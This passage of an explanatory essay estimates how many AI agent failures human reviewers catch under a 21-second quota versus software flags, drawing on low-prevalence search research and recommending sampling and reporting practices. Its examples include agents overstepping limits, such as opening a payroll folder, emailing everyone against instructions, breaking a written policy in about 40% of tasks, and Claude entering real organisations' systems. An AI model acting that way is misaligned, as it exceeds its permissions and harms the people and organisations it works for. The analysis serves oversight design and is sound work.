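But unlike many agent failures, a lesion can be visible in a single frame. Lesions were also common in the second study, in which doctors reported findings in about four-fifths of patients. Even with software, the shortest average reading time among the earlier studies tabulated in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding* is 1.9 minutes, more than five times London's quota.

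### Changing the assumptions

In the table below, each row changes one assumption and leaves the 5.8 hours of reviewer time as it was.

| Change | Found under the quota | Found by watching whole recordings | Found through flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.21 | 11.2 |
| Recordings last ten minutes | 2.2 | 1.3 | 11.2 |
| Recordings last ten hours | 0.04 | 0.02 | 11.2 |
| Problem visible for five minutes | 1.7 | 0.21 | 11.2 |
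| 40% of recordings have a problem | 7.2 | 4.2 | 224 |
| One recording in 23,500 has a problem | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Problem recognisable only from two distant moments | 0 | 0.21 | 7.8 |

The figures for flags assume at most 1,000 flags in total. That is doubtful for ten-hour recordings, since ten times as much footage would probably produce many more false flags. If there were 10,000 flags in no particular order, reviewers would find only about one problem.

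Quotas work best for short recordings, and many agents work in short bursts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At an assumed ten seconds per step, a ten-step run would last 100 seconds, and a reviewer on London's quota would see 42 of them.

The share of recordings with a problem depends heavily on what counts as a problem. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which web agents had to follow a written policy and broke it in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. At that rate, reviewing 12 of the 1,000 recordings would be enough to show that violations were common.

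Anthropic initially found Claude entering real organisations' systems at a rate of one in 23,500. If problems were that rare, quota reviewers would find one in about every 1,300 batches, or 7,600 hours of work. If the software flagged 70% of such problems, its flags would reduce this to 42 batches, or about 245 hours.

The last row covers problems where a reviewer has to connect two events. For example, a user asks the agent to email only the managers, and ten minutes later the agent emails everybody. A 42-second stretch can't include both events. Splitting the viewing into two random stretches hardly helps, because both would have to land in the right place. Reviewers would find 0.007 of the 20 problems that way. A reviewer who watches the whole recording sees both events but has to remember the first. The figure of 7.8 for flags assumes that the software has a separate 70% chance of flagging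 each event and shows the two together.

Reviewers could also choose which part of each recording to watch. If the problem were always visible in the last 30 seconds, they could watch only the ending and find 18 of the 20. An employer should do this for mistakes that remain visible in the finished work, such as a spreadsheet with an empty column. But watching only the ending wouldn't reveal that the agent had earlier opened the payroll folder and closed it again.

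### Rare problems are easier to miss

Experiments suggest that reviewers are worse at recognising problems when problems are rare, but all these calculations assume that rarity makes no difference. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. Later laboratory studies have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% just by making targets rarer, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues recount in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026).

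Experts at work show the same pattern. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports an experiment in which researchers slipped 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. About 1% of all the cases read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers. Six of them later read only the 100 test cases in one session, so half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12%. The settings also differed, since the first was a clinic and the second a laboratory. But lack of effort in the clinic is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists would presumably take more care with patients they thought were real.

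Rarity multiplied the radiologists' miss rate by 2.5. If it had the same effect on reviewers of flagged moments, they would miss half of the flagged problems instead of a fifth, and find seven instead of 11.

The effect could be worse under a quota. Although 2% of the recordings contain a problem, reviewers see so little of each recording that a problem would appear on their screens once in 2,500 recordings, or about once every two working days. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about airport security caught 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At 27%, quota reviewers would find 0.1 of the 20 problems. Flags raise the rate at which problems appear to about one in 70, so they help reviewers recognise problems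 as well as see them.

The effect also occurs when people watch continuously. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022), people watched an array of colour-changing discs for 15 minutes at a time and pressed a key when one turned green. They missed a larger share of targets when there were 10 than when there were 60. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), people looked for a letter among similar shapes that drifted across the screen. When a target appeared in 10% of six-second periods, they detected 37.3% of targets. A folder name is probably easier to spot, but a 90% recognition rate looks optimistic for someone watching an hour of mostly uneventful office work.

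Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the cause affects what an employer should do. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people demand more evidence before reporting a target, but didn't make them reliably worse at telling targets from other things. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean journals were less likely to publish weak results. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The researchers interrupted 60 people after a quarter of their searches to ask whether their thoughts had drifted. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses.

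If drifting attention is the main cause, shorter sessions and more varied work should help. If reviewers are demanding too much evidence, the employer needs to change what reviewers expect to see. Feedback can make this worse when problems are rare, because nearly every message confirms that a recording was fine. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, feedback after every decision was associated with a larger shift towards reporting nothing.

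An employer can choose which decisions get feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this choice in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. Among the known-answer images, which gave feedback, the share was 20% for some groups and 50% for others. People missed fewer cancerous cells when the share was 50%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

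More reviewers or more time may not be enough. In earlier data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when 10% of images showed one, and a majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than a single student. Another team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that improved detection was short bursts of searching in which targets were frequent and people received feedback, and it also caused more false alarms.

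Seeded items could therefore reduce misses as well as measure them, but they have to resemble the problems that matter. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that adding known targets with feedback to a search reduced misses, mainly for targets of the same type. Practice at spotting payroll folders might do little to help reviewers spot emails sent to the wrong people.

### Setting the time by case

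A flat 21 seconds is too long for some flags and much too short for others. Say the software produces 900 flags. For 800 of them, the reviewer only has to check something simple, such as whether the payroll folder is open. For the other 100, the reviewer has to compare the agent's actions with its instructions. A flat quota would allow 23 seconds for each flag. The employer could instead allow 12 seconds for each simple flag and 114 seconds for each of the others without adding staff time.

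At double speed, a reviewer can watch nearly four minutes of footage in 114 seconds. In Hu and colleagues' failed runs, the median gap between an error and its first visible sign was 17 steps, or just under three minutes at ten seconds a step. A 114-second review could therefore include both the error and the sign, but a 23-second review would be too short.

These times should be averages, not limits, because single decisions at Facebook took anywhere from a few seconds to many minutes, according to Makhijani and colleagues. Their "review value" could also be used to order the flags, if harm were estimated from whether the agent can still repeat the action or someone can still undo it, instead of from expected views.

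An employer can't work out how many reviewers it needs from the agent's success rate alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 29.6% of one system's runs and 39.2% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 recordings.

### Watching some cleared recordings in full

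The employer also needs to watch a random sample of cleared recordings from start to finish, because flags don't show which problems the software missed. The sample has to include recordings that the software didn't flag and nobody opened. Otherwise it would measure only the reviewers' mistakes.

In one hour a day, reviewers can watch two recordings at double speed. If the company produces 1,000 recordings a day and keeps the same 5.8 hours of reviewer time, that would leave 4.8 hours for flagged moments, and reviewers would find about nine problems a day instead of 11. They would miss fewer problems if they skipped only the least suspicious flags.

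In 250 working days, the reviewer would watch 500 cleared recordings. About 1.1% would contain a missed problem, so the reviewer would probably find five. That would put the share of cleared recordings with a problem between 0.3% and 2.3%, and the detection rate of the whole operation between about 30% and 75%. That range is still wide after a year's work, but the employer would learn far more from it than from a quota. The employer could narrow it with the stratified sampling that Wei and colleagues recommend for moderation.

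If reviewers found no problem in 300 randomly chosen recordings, the employer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all recordings contained a problem its reviewers could recognise. Watching 300 recordings at double speed would take 150 hours.

### Figures worth publishing

A company using the 21-second quota could truthfully announce that its reviewers had checked every recording with 93% accuracy, even though they had seen 1.2% of the footage and probably found none of the 20 problems.

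The company should therefore report the share of footage that people watched beside the number of recordings they opened. It should also report how many problems reviewers confirmed, how many recordings they marked by mistake, how many cleared recordings someone watched in full, and the results of those full viewings. If it publishes a prevalence or a detection rate, it should give the margin of error and say which kinds of problem the figure covers. It should report the software's detection rate on planted problems separately from the reviewers', since a combined rate wouldn't show which needs improvement.

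Makhijani and colleagues mention a Facebook system called CLARA that uses reviewers' decisions to estimate how common violations are and how often reviewers make each kind of mistake. But Halevy and colleagues warned that some violations are so rare that it is hard to design meaningful measures for them. For problems as rare as one in 23,500, a company would do better to publish how much it searched and how than to publish a precise-looking rate.

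### What would show the estimate to be wrong

An employer could test the quota result by adding 500 recordings with known problems, each visible for 30 seconds at a random point, to 4,500 recordings without problems. Reviewing all 5,000 at 21 seconds each would take about 29 hours. By the estimate, reviewers would find nine of the 500, though chance alone could plausibly make that four to 15. If they found 50, the estimate would be badly wrong. The test would make quota review look somewhat better than it is, because problems would be more common than in real work.

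The reviewing software should record which seconds each reviewer watched. The employer could then tell whether a reviewer missed a problem by skipping that part of the recording or saw the problem and dismissed it. More time or better flags would help reviewers who skip problems, and training or different feedback would help those who dismiss them.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that an agent's violation stays visible for 30 seconds, since nobody seems to have measured this. It could be measured from the recordings that people watch in full. If a typical violation stayed on screen for 20 minutes, quota reviewers would find about six of the 20 violations, and the case for the quota would be much stronger.

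To test the flagging result, someone other than the software's developers should plant problems of kinds the developers didn't know about. If the software still flagged 70% of them, employers could rely on flags for most of the review. If it flagged fewer than 2% or 3%, reviewers would do no better with flags than with the quota.
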